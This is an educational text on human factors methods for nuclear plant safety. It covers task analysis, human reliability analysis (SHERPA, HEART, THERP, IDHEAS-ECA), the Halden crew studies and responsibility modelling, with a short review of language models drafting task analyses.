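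Asking experts may not be enough to find out how they make decisions. Annett describes a case in which skilled operators were unsure which cues they used for an important decision. Researchers blocked different sources of information one at a time and found that the operators were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. A designer who moved them to a quiet control room would have unknowingly removed their most important cue.

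The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, partly through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks an expert to recall one difficult incident and goes over it several times. The first pass produces a plain account, and the second a timeline with the points where the expert could have acted differently. The interviewer then asks about each of those points, and finishes with hypothetical changes to the incident. A supervisor who had dealt with the harder Halden accident might hear questions like these:

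- What did you notice just before you suspected a broken tube?
- What else could have explained it?
- What would have changed your mind?
- What would a newly qualified supervisor have missed?

The interview might show that the supervisor became suspicious because one generator's level rose faster than the others even though the crew was feeding them equally. That would give designers a reason to display the levels side by side, and trainers a pattern to teach. Real tube ruptures are rare, so analysts would usually have to ask about simulator sessions. An expert who knows how the incident ended may also remember the early signs as clearer than they were.

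Applied cognitive task analysis is a quicker version, which Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published in 1998 for practitioners without a background in cognitive psychology. It has three interviews:

1. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and points out which ones require difficult thinking.
2. In a "knowledge audit", the expert gives examples of skill in those steps, such as noticing something others miss, working around a problem or realising that an instrument is wrong.
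3. The expert talks through a simulated incident, explaining at each stage what is happening, which cues matter and what mistakes a novice might make.

The analyst combines the answers in a table of cognitive demands. For the tube rupture, the analyst might enter "recognising a broken tube behind a broken steam pipe" as one difficult part of the work. This is difficult because the pipe break explains most of the symptoms. The common error is to stop looking once that explanation seems to fit. Experts look for any reading that the pipe break does not explain.

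These methods supplement a hierarchical analysis. Analysts use the hierarchy to choose which decisions to explore in interviews. Without it, they could spend days studying expertise that has little effect on safety.

### Mapping constraints instead of steps

Both approaches assume that analysts know roughly what the operator will need to do. Cognitive work analysis, which Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed and Kim Vicente set out in a 1999 book, starts instead from the limits on what anyone could do. Vicente compared a task analysis to a set of directions, which is quicker to follow, and an analysis of the work domain to a map, which is more useful when a road is closed.

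The full method has five parts, which cover the system itself, the decisions needed to control it, the strategies available for making those decisions, how people and machines could share the work, and the skills workers need. The first part, work domain analysis, describes the plant at several levels, from its purposes, through the physical laws and processes that serve them, down to individual pumps and valves.

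For a steam generator, one of those laws is that water cannot appear from nowhere:

change in stored water = supply + leak through the tubes − steam leaving

Suppose the radiation instruments have failed and E-0 does not lead to the right procedure. If a steam generator's water supply is off but its store of water is still growing, the extra water must be coming through its tubes. The water-balance equation contains no steps, but a crew could use it in an accident that no procedure writer had foreseen. A designer could build a display that calculates the balance for each generator. The designer would have to allow for sudden falls in pressure, which make steam bubbles expand and can raise the measured level without adding any water.

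Hierarchical analysis is the better choice when the tasks are known and the team has to write procedures, plan training or prove that a crew can finish in time. Work domain analysis is more useful for a new type of plant whose tasks nobody has defined yet, or for displays that must help in unexpected situations, but it does not by itself show whether the crew can close the valves in 20 minutes. Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010) compared the two approaches in *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* and concluded that the results were highly complementary and that designers would benefit from using both.

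However, using both is expensive, and the evidence for cognitive work analysis also has weaknesses. The approach was already more than ten years old when *Work Domain Analysis* (2005), a report from Australia's defence science organisation, set out to describe the first part of the method more explicitly so that researchers could test at least some of it.

### Checking time and workload

An analyst can use a task analysis to check whether the crew has enough time. To find the margin, they add up the time required and subtract it from the time available. Both times have to be measured from the same moment, here the rupture.

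The example below uses the Halden study's 20-minute limit and its figures for the trip, E-0 and the valves. The two to three minutes for naming the generator is an assumption.

| Stage | Quick crew (minutes) | Slow crew (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the accident and trip the reactor | 3 | 5 |
| Work through E-0 to step 19 | 8 | 10 |
| Identify the damaged generator | 2 | 3 |
| Close the valves | 3 | 3 |
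| **Time required** | **16** | **21** |
| **Margin** | **4** | **−1** |

The slow crew misses the limit even though the midpoint of the two totals, 18.5 minutes, looks acceptable. Designers therefore need to know the spread of times as well as the average. *InSight-R* similarly treats individual steps that sometimes take far longer than usual as risks in themselves. The slow total may be too pessimistic, however, because it is for a crew that is slow at every stage. Timing whole crews in a simulator would be a better test than adding up separate estimates.

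The breakdown also shows where a change would help. If the procedure writers moved the radiation check from step 19 to halfway through those steps, a slow crew would save about five minutes. But the steps in E-0 come first for a reason, so the team would have to show that delaying some of them was safe. If the damaged generator's level starts well below 10 per cent, there may also be a wait that no crew can shorten.

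A crew can finish its tasks in time and still have a dangerously high workload. ONR expects companies to assess workload before a plant is commissioned, for both normal running and faults. Annett cites a case in which analysts used a form of hierarchical task analysis to pick out 56 critical tasks at a new nuclear power station and assess the workload. The designers used a mixture of better displays, staffing and automation to deal with the problems found.

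The NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is a common way to measure workload. After a simulator session, each operator rates six aspects of the work from 0 to 100. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of aspects and chooses which of the two contributed more to the workload. The number of times an aspect wins is its weight. A supervisor's invented scores might look like this:

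| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Poor performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **1,080** |

The workload score is 1,080 ÷ 15 = 72. There is no agreed score that counts as overload, so the index is most useful for comparing designs or crew members. If the supervisor scores 72 and the assisting operator 35, the team could move some of the supervisor's work to the operator. The ratings are subjective and given after the session, so they can miss a short overload in the middle of a long one. The task analysis can help by showing where one person has to attend to two goals at once.

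### Whether different analysts agree

Much of this depends on the analyst's judgement, and there is little direct evidence on whether two analysts would produce the same analysis. Annett acknowledges this and describes several studies that provide indirect evidence.

Ainsworth and Marshall surveyed 30 task analyses from the defence industry in 1998. Only half specified a stopping rule, a third had no diagrams, and only a minority reported recommendations and how the analysts had derived them. The most insightful analyses tended to come from people with the most human factors experience. Patrick, Gregov and Halliday taught a small group of students the main features of the method and had them analyse making a cup of tea or painting a door. The students did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy. A second group, given more training, did better but still had problems.

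The student experiments show that the method is difficult to learn, but not how much trained analysts disagree. To find out, researchers would have to give several experienced analysts the same task and compare the goals, plans and stopping points in their analyses. Disagreement would matter if only one analyst noticed that the water level gives misleading feedback, but not if two analysts grouped the valve work differently and still identified the same missing instrument.

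The survey also helps explain a disagreement about what the method is for. AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists among the method's disadvantages that it is mainly descriptive and usually does not lead directly to design solutions. Annett insists that a description becomes an analysis only when it identifies problems and proposes remedies, and that analysts should then test the remedies. He also admits that they rarely, if ever, report such tests. AHRQ's criticism is therefore a fair account of common practice, though not of what the method's inventors intended.

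### Task analyses drafted by language models

Language models can write a plausible task analysis in minutes. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) tested one on a steam generator tube rupture. They used Claude Opus 4.1; much stronger models have since been released. The model wrote a simple and a complicated version of the accident, then analysed the crew's work using IDHEAS-ECA, an NRC method for human reliability analysis that includes a task analysis. It was given no plant procedures or performance data. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

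The model's output showed extensive knowledge of nuclear plants. It described realistic equipment faults and correctly identified the main things the crew had to do. But the model skipped the narrative, the timeline and the task analysis that should follow them, and went straight to listing possible human failures. It also divided the work too finely for the method. For instance, it treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate events, but the experts said analysts usually combine them because each affects the other.

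Some of the model's mistakes would be hard for a non-specialist to spot. It counted alarms that sound before the reactor trips as cues for the crew. Crews do see these alarms, but analysts using this method typically count only cues named in the emergency procedures. The model gave the crew from 10 to 25 minutes after the rupture to isolate the generator, which looks reasonable compared with the Halden limits of 20 and 25 minutes but wasn't based on a particular plant. Hildebrandt and Arigi also warn that some of its pressure settings may have come from different plant designs.

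The test gives no accuracy rate, because the experts did not score the analysis and there was no human-written one to compare it with. It covered one model, which had only a general instruction and its own knowledge. A model given the method's manual, the plant's procedures and an instruction to complete each step might have avoided many of these errors.

*Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes having a language model work through the analysis one step at a time. For each critical task, the model would fill in fixed fields such as the actor, cue, action and timing, and give a source for each. If the relevant page of the procedure were missing, it would have to report the gap and stop, which reviewers could test by leaving the page out. The paper illustrates the idea with a tube rupture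 but does not measure whether it works. These controls should make invented plant details easier to catch, but they cannot recover a cue that nobody has written down, such as the sound of a machine.

Other studies use language models for parts of this work. At Idaho National Laboratory, Wilcken and Gribok (2026) use one to help turn paper operating procedures into structured hierarchies that software can read. This could save analysts a lot of copying, but a procedure's headings and steps are only the starting point for a task analysis. In *Comparison of Human and AI-Driven Interview Data Analysis in Industrial Work Context*, Tammela, Aromaa and Lammi (2026) gave ChatGPT 5 Pro the transcripts of interviews with five workers who had lifted a load with a crane. ChatGPT reached largely the same main findings as two researchers with over 20 years' experience each. This is encouraging for cognitive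 task analysis, which produces many pages of transcript, but people conducted the interviews, and much of an interviewer's skill is in choosing the next question.

Language models may be weak at writing hierarchies. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) tested language models on writing formal planning models for software. About 20 per cent of the ordinary planning models had valid syntax, compared with 1 per cent of the hierarchical ones. This result applies only loosely to task analysis, because a human reader can overlook a misplaced bracket that would stop a computer. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found weaknesses in the work of both ChatGPT and Gemini when each carried out two other safety assessment methods on its own.

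Generative AI models can be inconsistent, as people can. SAIHFER Lab's *Gen AI Human Factors Workflow Model*, from the University of Wisconsin, warns that the same prompts can produce different answers in a new chat. A team could easily measure this variation by running a prompt 20 times and comparing the goals, plans and errors in each draft. Even if all 20 drafts matched, they could contain the same mistake, so operators would still need to check the analysis against the real plant.

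## Finding operator errors and estimating how likely they are

A task analysis describes how the work should go. Human reliability analysis builds on this: analysts predict what could go wrong at each step, then estimate the probability of the errors that matter to safety.

ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) separates errors made long before an accident, such as miscalibrating a radiation monitor, from errors that start an accident and errors in responding to one. ONR also expects companies to consider violations, which are deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule.

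### Predicting errors with SHERPA

David Embrey published the systematic human error reduction and prediction approach (SHERPA) in 1986. The analyst classifies each goal at the bottom of the task hierarchy as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication, or a selection between alternatives. Each class has a short list of possible errors. For instance, an operator can perform an action too early, leave it out, or do it to the wrong object. An operator retrieving information can get the wrong information or none. For each goal, the analyst keeps only the errors that are credible.

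For each error, the analyst records the consequence and whether a later step would let the crew recover. According to *What is an error?*, an online introduction, the analyst then rates the error's probability and its criticality (how likely a severe consequence is) as low, medium or high, and finally suggests a remedy. The table below shows this analysis for two steps in isolating the damaged steam generator, with ratings invented for illustration.

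| Step and class | Credible error | Consequence | Chance to recover | Probability | Criticality | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1. Compare radiation readings (retrieval) | No reading, because an instrument has failed | Crew cannot tell which generator is damaged | Comparing water levels at 3.2 | Low | High | Show the levels side by side |
| 3.1 | Reading the wrong generator's value | Crew isolates a healthy generator | Level in the damaged one keeps rising | Low | High | Group displays by generator |
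| 4.2.3. Close the supply valve (action) | Leaving the valve open | Damaged generator may overfill | Supply flow reading | Low | High | Add an alarm for continued flow |
| 4.2.3 | Closing another generator's valve | Healthy generator loses its water | Supply flow readings for both | Low | High | Separate the switches |
| 4.2.3 | Closing it before the level reaches 10 per cent | Water may not cover the tubes | Level reading | Medium | Medium | Mark 10 per cent on the display |

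SHERPA works on almost any device. Stanton and Baber used it on a vending machine in *Error by design*. *Using SHERPA to predict design-induced error on the flight deck* (2005) reports that earlier validation studies suggested it was among the best tools for predicting errors.

But an analyst who goes through the steps one at a time can miss mistakes that don't belong to any single step. For example, a crew in the harder Halden accident can wrongly blame the broken steam pipe for everything without misreading a display or turning the wrong switch. An analyst is more likely to find this error by interviewing experts about their decisions than by filling in the table.

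### Estimating a probability with HEART

"Low" and "high" are enough for choosing remedies, but a risk assessment needs numbers. Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985 as a quick way to produce them. The analyst matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a nominal error probability, and then adjusts that figure for conditions that make errors more likely:

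error probability = nominal probability × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

M is the most a condition can multiply the error probability by, and A is the proportion of that effect, from 0 to 1, that the analyst thinks applies. As A goes from 0 to 1, the bracket rises from 1, where the condition has no effect, to M.

Suppose a newly qualified operator has to isolate the damaged generator in a hurry. The closest task type is shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. HEART's published tables give this a nominal probability of 0.003, with multipliers of 11 for a shortage of time and 3 for inexperience. The analyst judges that 0.4 of the time effect and 0.5 of the inexperience effect apply:

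- shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- error probability: 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03

The operator would therefore fail about 3 times in 100. HEART also gives bounds for each task type, here 0.0008 to 0.007, so the adjusted figure could be between 0.008 and 0.07.

The analyst chooses the proportions by judgement. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), which compares HEART and other methods with the performance of the Halden crews, notes that HEART has no scale for choosing between, say, 0.2 and 0.6. In this example, using 0.2 for the shortage of time would give an error probability of 0.018, and 0.6 would give 0.042.

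The choice of task type matters much more. An analyst might class identifying the generator from conflicting readings as a complex task needing a high level of comprehension and skill, which has a nominal error probability of 0.16. The same adjustments would then give 1.6, which the analyst has to cut to 1, meaning certain failure. Two reasonable analysts could therefore disagree about whether the operator will nearly always succeed or always fail.

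The evidence for the multipliers is also uneven. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed some 25,000 papers, but only 180 had suitable participants, at least ten people per condition, and usable error counts. They kept 32 of the 38 original multipliers, some because new studies supported them and others because nothing contradicted them. They raised the other six, including emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 and inconsistent displays or procedures from 1.2 to 3. They also added multipliers for distraction (up to 4) and time of day (2.4). They selected studies carefully, but Williams was assessing his own method and his company helped pay for the work.

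HEART's conditions are examples of performance shaping factors, which most methods use in some form. These factors can also lower an error probability. A well-rehearsed procedure should do so, but HEART has no way to apply a separate reduction for it. The factors also need careful definitions, because a crew can feel rushed with plenty of time left or relaxed with too little. The Halden study used "adequacy of time" for the difference between the time available and the time needed, and "time pressure" for the crew's feeling of being short of time.

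### Why a second checker helps less than expected

Suppose another operator checks the choice of generator, and each of them would be wrong 3 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or less than once in a thousand. But their errors may not be independent, because they may look at the same faulty instrument, share the same training, or trust each other.

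The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC, adjusts for dependence between two people's errors. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and uses an equation to find the chance that the second person fails, given that the first has failed. The equation uses N, the probability that the second person would fail if the tasks were independent.

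| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | Result if N = 0.03 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.079 | 0.0024 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.17 | 0.0051 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.515 | 0.015 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

With high dependence, the checker catches slightly less than half of the errors instead of 97 per cent. A better checker would barely help. If N fell from 0.03 to 0.001, the checker would still miss about half, because (1 + 0.001) / 2 is 0.5005.

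Weakening the connection between the two people is more useful. ONR lists similar tasks, the same staff, closeness in time, and shared locations, displays or cues as sources of dependence. It suggests using different instruments or dividing the steps between people differently. A checker who works out the answer from the water levels before hearing the supervisor's choice adds much more than one who hears the supervisor name a generator and then glances at the same radiation display.

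Dependence can also affect a whole series of actions. If an accident becomes serious only after three errors, each with a probability of 0.01, multiplying the probabilities gives one in a million. But a heavy workload or a poor safety culture could make all three errors more likely at once. When the calculated probability is this low, an error that nobody predicted may also be the main danger. Analysts therefore set a limiting value and do not claim a human error probability below it. ONR tells inspectors to look closely at any claimed probability below 1 in 100,000, whether for one event or a whole sequence.

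### IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC's commissioners asked for either a single method of human reliability analysis or guidance on when to use each method. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (NRC, 2022) describes a new method that the agency's staff developed partly in response. The method covers situations that older ones did not, such as the use of portable emergency equipment.

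The analyst writes an account of the accident with a timeline, defines the human failure, and picks out the critical tasks, which are those the crew cannot afford to fail. The next step is to decide which of five mental or team functions each critical task needs. In the tube rupture, these might be:

- detection, such as noticing the radiation alarm
- understanding, such as realising that a tube has broken
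- decision-making, such as choosing which generator to isolate
- action, such as closing the valves
- coordination between teams, such as asking field operators to work a valve by hand.

The analyst then assesses 20 performance shaping factors. Three of them supply the basic error probabilities: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Weights for the other 17, including training, noise and fatigue, adjust these probabilities. Combining the results gives Pc, the probability that the crew fails because of a mistake in one of the five functions.

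A crew can also do everything right but finish too late. Pt is the probability that the time required is longer than the time available. The two combine as follows:

overall error probability = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

The part after the minus sign is the probability that the crew makes no critical mistake and also finishes in time.

The earlier time check for isolating the generator gave 16 minutes for a quick crew and 21 for a slow one, against a limit of 20. If the times follow a bell curve, with 5 per cent of crews faster than 16 minutes and 5 per cent slower than 21, about 16 per cent of crews will miss the limit, so Pt is about 0.16. With an invented Pc of 0.02, the overall probability of failure is 1 − (0.98 × 0.84), or about 0.18. Most of that comes from lack of time, so better displays would make little difference unless they also saved time. Moving the radiation check forward in the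 first procedure would save enough time to bring Pt close to zero, reducing the overall probability to about 0.02.

This improves on methods that use a standard curve to convert available time into a probability of failure. ONR warns that such curves have proved invalid in at least two cases. However, Pt is only as accurate as the estimated times, and an analyst who assumes that all crews work at about the same speed will underestimate Pt.

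### Comparing predictions with real crews

The international study at Halden is the best evidence on whether these methods work, though it was done too early to test IDHEAS-ECA. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 analyses of how crews would handle two versions of a tube rupture and two versions of a loss of feedwater, in which the steam generators lose their normal water supply. The analysts received descriptions of the accidents, procedures and training, but not the crews' results. The assessors didn't see those results until they had reviewed the analyses.

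The tube rupture results show how much difficulty depends on the situation.

| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Notice a leaking relief valve whose indicator shows "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged generator, harder version | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure, harder version | 2 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure, basic version | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged generator, basic version | 1 of 14 |
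| Cool the reactor's water, basic version | 1 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor's water, harder version | 0 of 14 |
| Deal with the same leaking valve when its indicator shows "open" | 0 of 7 |
| Stop safety injection | 0 of 14 |

The clearest result came from the leaking valve. The crews had the same training and the leak was the same size, but all seven failed when the indicator was wrong and none failed when it was right. The false indicator was especially hard to overcome within the five-minute limit because clearer signs of a leak appeared only later.

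Even without the highest and lowest figures for each task, the analysts' estimates for the same tube rupture task differed by up to about a hundredfold. Their estimates for the loss of feedwater differed by about tenfold or slightly more. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, which is a problem for regulators who assume that a simple method will at least be cautious.

The predictions for the hardest tasks were often too optimistic. Some analysts paid too little attention to diagnosis because they assumed that the emergency procedures would guide crews correctly. Others, including a Czech team, identified many of the problems that crews would have with the leaking valve but still gave too low a probability of failure. A Finnish team's probabilities for the tube ruptures were generally consistent with the results. However, the team had trouble identifying the factors that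 made the tasks difficult, so a plant that relied on its analysis could fix the wrong thing despite having a reasonable estimate of the risk.

The analysts also tended to assume a typical crew, but the real crews differed a lot in how they shared work, held meetings and moved through the procedures.

THERP's dependence equations were too pessimistic in the loss-of-feedwater scenario. Crews had to start an emergency cooling method before the steam generators boiled dry, but in the harder version two of the three level instruments gave false readings. Seven of the ten crews with usable results missed this deadline. Most analyst teams thought a crew that had failed once would probably struggle again, but all seven started the cooling before the later deadline for preventing core damage. Once the steam generators were dry, the false readings became flat lines, which made the fault easier to spot.

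Seven crews are too few to measure dependence precisely, but their results suggest that high dependence is unlikely. If each crew had at least a 50 per cent chance of failing again, the chance of all seven succeeding would be less than 1 per cent. With moderate dependence, that chance could be as high as 34 per cent, so the results don't rule out moderate dependence. They suggest that analysts should consider what new information will reach the crew between two tasks, as well as whether the same people are doing both.

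The sample also limits what the study can show about rare errors. If crews fail at a task 5 per cent of the time, there is still a 49 per cent chance that all 14 crews will succeed. A result of 0 failures in 14 attempts therefore cannot distinguish a fairly unreliable task from an extremely reliable one. Risk assessments often depend on low error probabilities, which the study could hardly test.

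Most methods in the international study had only one team, so nobody could tell how much of the spread in results came from the methods and how much from the people using them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a smaller follow-up with crews on an American plant's simulator, which addressed consistency between analysts and the value of visiting the plant. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019), a series of papers on both studies, includes comparisons between teams that used the same method. Regulators need this comparison most, since ONR expects a second analyst to arrive at a similar result.

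### The objection to counting errors

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel devised CREAM, one of the methods in the Halden study, but later came to reject the idea behind it. Hollnagel argues that people succeed by constantly adjusting to conditions that procedures do not fully describe. The same adjustments occasionally lead to failure, and observers who know the outcome then call them errors. On this view, counting errors reveals little about how work normally succeeds, and a programme to remove them could also remove the flexibility that keeps a plant safe. *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, accepts that research on error has been useful but concludes that the field must move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems.

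Some of the Halden results support Hollnagel. In the harder tube rupture, most crews found the damaged generator by interpreting its rising water level rather than by following a step in the procedure. Every crew eventually isolated it, including the seven that the study counted as failures because they were late.

Successes could be misleading too. Three crews started emergency cooling in time in the harder loss of feedwater, so a table of successes and failures would record all three as good performances. But two of them had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met a different condition in the procedure for starting the cooling. The third recognised the false readings but then waited so long to act that an expert rated its performance 1 out of 5.

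Practitioners reply that a risk assessment needs a number for the crew just as it needs one for a pump. Leaving the crew out means assuming that people never fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tube breaks once in 200 years of operation. If the crew has an 18 per cent chance of isolating the generator too late, a break followed by late isolation will happen about once in 1,100 years. Reducing the chance to 2 per cent makes it once in 10,000 years. The company can then compare the cost and benefit of a better procedure with those of a new pump. Hollnagel's account explains why the crew might be late, but on its own it does not help the company choose between them.

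The practitioners are right that the decision needs some estimate, but the Halden results show that a single figure is not very reliable. A hundredfold spread could easily reverse the choice between the procedure and the pump. The company should therefore repeat the comparison with much higher and much lower error probabilities, and treat the choice as settled only if it stays the same.

A company still needs to analyse human error in detail even if it assumes the worst. ONR describes companies that set every human error probability to 1, show that the plant still meets its safety target, and conclude that they need no detailed analysis. Their calculation may be correct if they have found every relevant error, but it gives them no reason to fix a cause of error such as a misleading valve indicator.

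## Modelling who is responsible for what in an organisation

Task analysis and human reliability analysis start with work that a known person has to do, so analysts can miss work that nobody is doing. After a steam generator tube rupture, the crew may need staff elsewhere on the site to test water samples from each generator. Suppose the control room expects the duty chemist to start sampling when the radiation alarm sounds, but the chemist expects a telephone call. Nobody would then take the samples, even if an analyst had described both jobs correctly.

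Problems can also come from an organisation's reporting lines. Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment* (2007), describes a hospital where nurses delayed recording empty beds, like the ward sister in the earlier example. An admissions secretary allocated beds, but nurses recorded when beds became free. The bed manager could not order the nurses to update the database sooner, because they reported to a nursing director in another branch of the hierarchy. Neither a better screen nor more training would have changed that. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager, a former nurse, did not believe it and rang the wards or walked round them.

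### From ORDIT to St Andrews

Computer scientists developed responsibility modelling to find out what organisations need from their software. In 1993 Blyth, Chudge, Dobson and Strens published ORDIT, a method that included diagrams of the responsibilities people hold towards one another. According to *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis* (Simpson, 2017), Strens and Dobson left resources to separate models. Their approach therefore could not represent someone failing to meet a responsibility because they lacked information or equipment.

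Dobson and Ian Sommerville later argued that a role is a set of relationships, each between someone who holds a responsibility and someone who gave it to them. Sommerville's 2007 chapter added a graphical notation that separates two kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility, in Dobson's sense, is a duty to make something happen or prevent it. Consequential responsibility means taking the blame or credit for the result. A machine can have causal responsibility, but only a person, role or organisation can have consequential responsibility. Someone who delegates a job normally keeps the consequential responsibility for it.

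The 2007 notation also linked each goal to the evidence that would show whether the holder had met it, such as entry logs for the security of a building. Safety cases also link claims to evidence. Russell Lock, Tim Storer, Gordon Baxter and Sommerville later used a simpler notation that people outside software engineering could read. It has no separate symbol for evidence, so it is easier to explain but less directly useful for a safety case.

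### The definition and the notation

The St Andrews group defines a responsibility as an agent's duty to achieve, maintain or avoid a particular state, within the norms of the organisation and of society. In a tube rupture, for example, the crew must achieve isolation of the damaged generator, maintain cooling of the core and avoid overfilling the generator. Because the definition includes norms, how someone acts counts as well as the result. Lock, Storer and Sommerville (2009), in *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis*, give the example of a doctor who follows the correct procedures and so may have met the responsibility for a patient's care even if the patient dies.

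A model has three kinds of element:

- Responsibilities, which the modeller draws as rectangles with rounded corners.
- Agents, which are people, roles, organisations or automated systems, with their names in angle brackets.
- Resources, which agents use to meet their responsibilities. Names of physical resources, such as ambulances, go in square brackets, and names of information resources, such as maps, go between vertical bars.

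Lines between the elements show how they are related. An agent can be "responsible for" something, "have" a resource, be "subordinate to" another agent or "act as" the holder of a role. Modellers label any other relationship in their own words. They usually leave out how an agent will do the work, because that is for the agent to decide.

### The Carlisle flood plan

The group's best-known example is a plan for evacuating parts of Carlisle, in north-west England, which flooded badly in 2005. The water reached the police and fire headquarters, disrupting communications. Sommerville, Storer and Lock (2008), in *Responsibility Modelling for Civil Emergency Planning*, explain that emergencies are too unpredictable for planners to list every action. Plans instead state what each organisation should be responsible for, usually in long documents where omissions are hard to notice.

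Sommerville, Lock and Storer (2012) show in *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems* how the plan divided the evacuation. Silver Command is a control room with officers from all the emergency services.

| Responsibility | Agent |
|---|---|
| Initiate the evacuation | Silver Command |
| Coordinate it and maintain security | Police |
| Search and rescue | Fire service |
| Provide transport | District council |
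| Set up reception centres | County council |
| Collect evacuee information | Nobody |

The researchers found the gap in the last row when they drew the model. Simpson reports that all the organisations had assumed the information would be available and had not considered who would gather it. Without this information, rescuers could waste time searching for people who had already left.

### Asking what could go wrong with a resource

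Analysts examine a model more closely by applying guidewords adapted from hazard and operability studies (HAZOPS). The chemical company ICI developed HAZOPS to find out what would happen if, say, a flow in a plant was too high or went backwards. *Responsibility Modelling*, a 2011 handbook entry by Lock, Sommerville and Storer, applies five guidewords to the at-risk register, a list the council shares with the emergency services to show them whom to evacuate.

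| Guideword | Likelihood and severity | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low, minor | List may be out of date when needed | Allow updates during the emergency |
| Late | Medium, severe | Delay may cost lives | Keep copies in several places |
| Never | Low, severe | Delay may cost lives | Keep copies in several places |
| Insufficient | Low, medium | Services use resources inefficiently | Check the level of detail at regular reviews |
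| Incorrect | High, variable | Crews go to empty homes and miss occupied ones | Update more often |

Some of these actions conflict. Keeping more copies protects against a late or missing list, but it gives the council more to correct, and an incorrect list was the most likely problem. Simpson describes ambulances going to the wrong places in the flood because organisations had not kept their shared information up to date. More frequent updates would not fix every error. Lists in Cumbria, the county around Carlisle, left out people staying in caravan parks, so the parks appeared empty. Updating the lists would have helped only if somebody had also decided to count those people.

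The guidewords vary between papers. The 2009 version replaces "incorrect" with "impaired" and adds "incapable", for something that is in the plan but cannot happen. It also applies guidewords to the lines in the diagram, not just the elements, which can matter for blame. For example, a chemist sending sample results too late could delay the isolation as much as the supervisor reading them too late. The supervisor may be at fault if the results arrived on time, but cannot fairly be blamed for not using results that the chemist sent too late.

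### Six questions about information

Engineers can also use these models to decide what information a new system must provide. They ask the people involved six questions about each responsibility. The answers below come from the evacuation.

| Question | Answer for the evacuation |
|---|---|
| What information does the holder need? | Maps, assembly points, unsafe routes, available transport, and a list of places such as schools and care homes whose occupants need help |
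| Which channels carry it? | A data link to printers at the local command centre, and radio from Silver Command |
| Where does it come from? | Both councils, the police, the fire service and the Environment Agency |
| What information does the work produce, and why record it? | Which premises are empty, when they were evacuated and by whom, so that units can coordinate and investigators can check later |
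| Which channels carry the new information? | Radio or word of mouth to the local command centre, then email, fax or radio to Silver Command |
| What happens if information is unavailable, inaccurate, incomplete, late or early? | Without the list of schools and care homes, someone has to check premises in person, which delays the evacuation |

Sommerville and colleagues turned the answers into requirements for a coordination system. For example, the system must keep its own copy of the council's list of priority premises, because the original may be unavailable at night. The council must update the copy when the coordination centre opens. This resolves much of the conflict between availability and accuracy, because the copy may be out of date for a while but the council has a duty to correct it.

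At a nuclear plant, the engineers could ask the same questions about the water samples. They might learn that the chemist reports results by telephone to a supervisor who is already on another call. That would be a reason to send the results to a control room display as well, even though neither person's task is difficult.

### Seven ways to fail

Sommerville identified six ways the assignment of responsibilities can lead to failure. Baxter and Sommerville (2011), in *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience*, repeated them and added conflict as a seventh. The examples here are invented and concern a tube rupture.

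| Failure | Example | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody has to take water samples at night | Does every responsibility have an agent, including when things go wrong? |
| Duplicated | Two operators both adjust the same generator's water supply | Do any responsibilities overlap? |
| Not communicated | The plan names the duty chemist, but nobody has told the chemist | Do the holders recognise their responsibilities in the model? |
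| Misassigned | The chemist on call cannot use the sampling equipment | Does the holder have the skills and resources? |
| Overload | The supervisor must direct the crew and brief the authorities at the same time | What else must this person do at that moment? |
| Fragility | Only one person on shift can work a certain valve by hand | Who takes over if the holder is unavailable? |
| Conflict | One manager must both keep the plant running and decide when to stop it for safety checks | Do this person's roles pull in different directions? |

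Two agents with the same responsibility can make a system safer if one is a backup and both know when the backup should act. People may also find a way to do a job that the organisation should have given to someone else. The table therefore lists possible faults to investigate.

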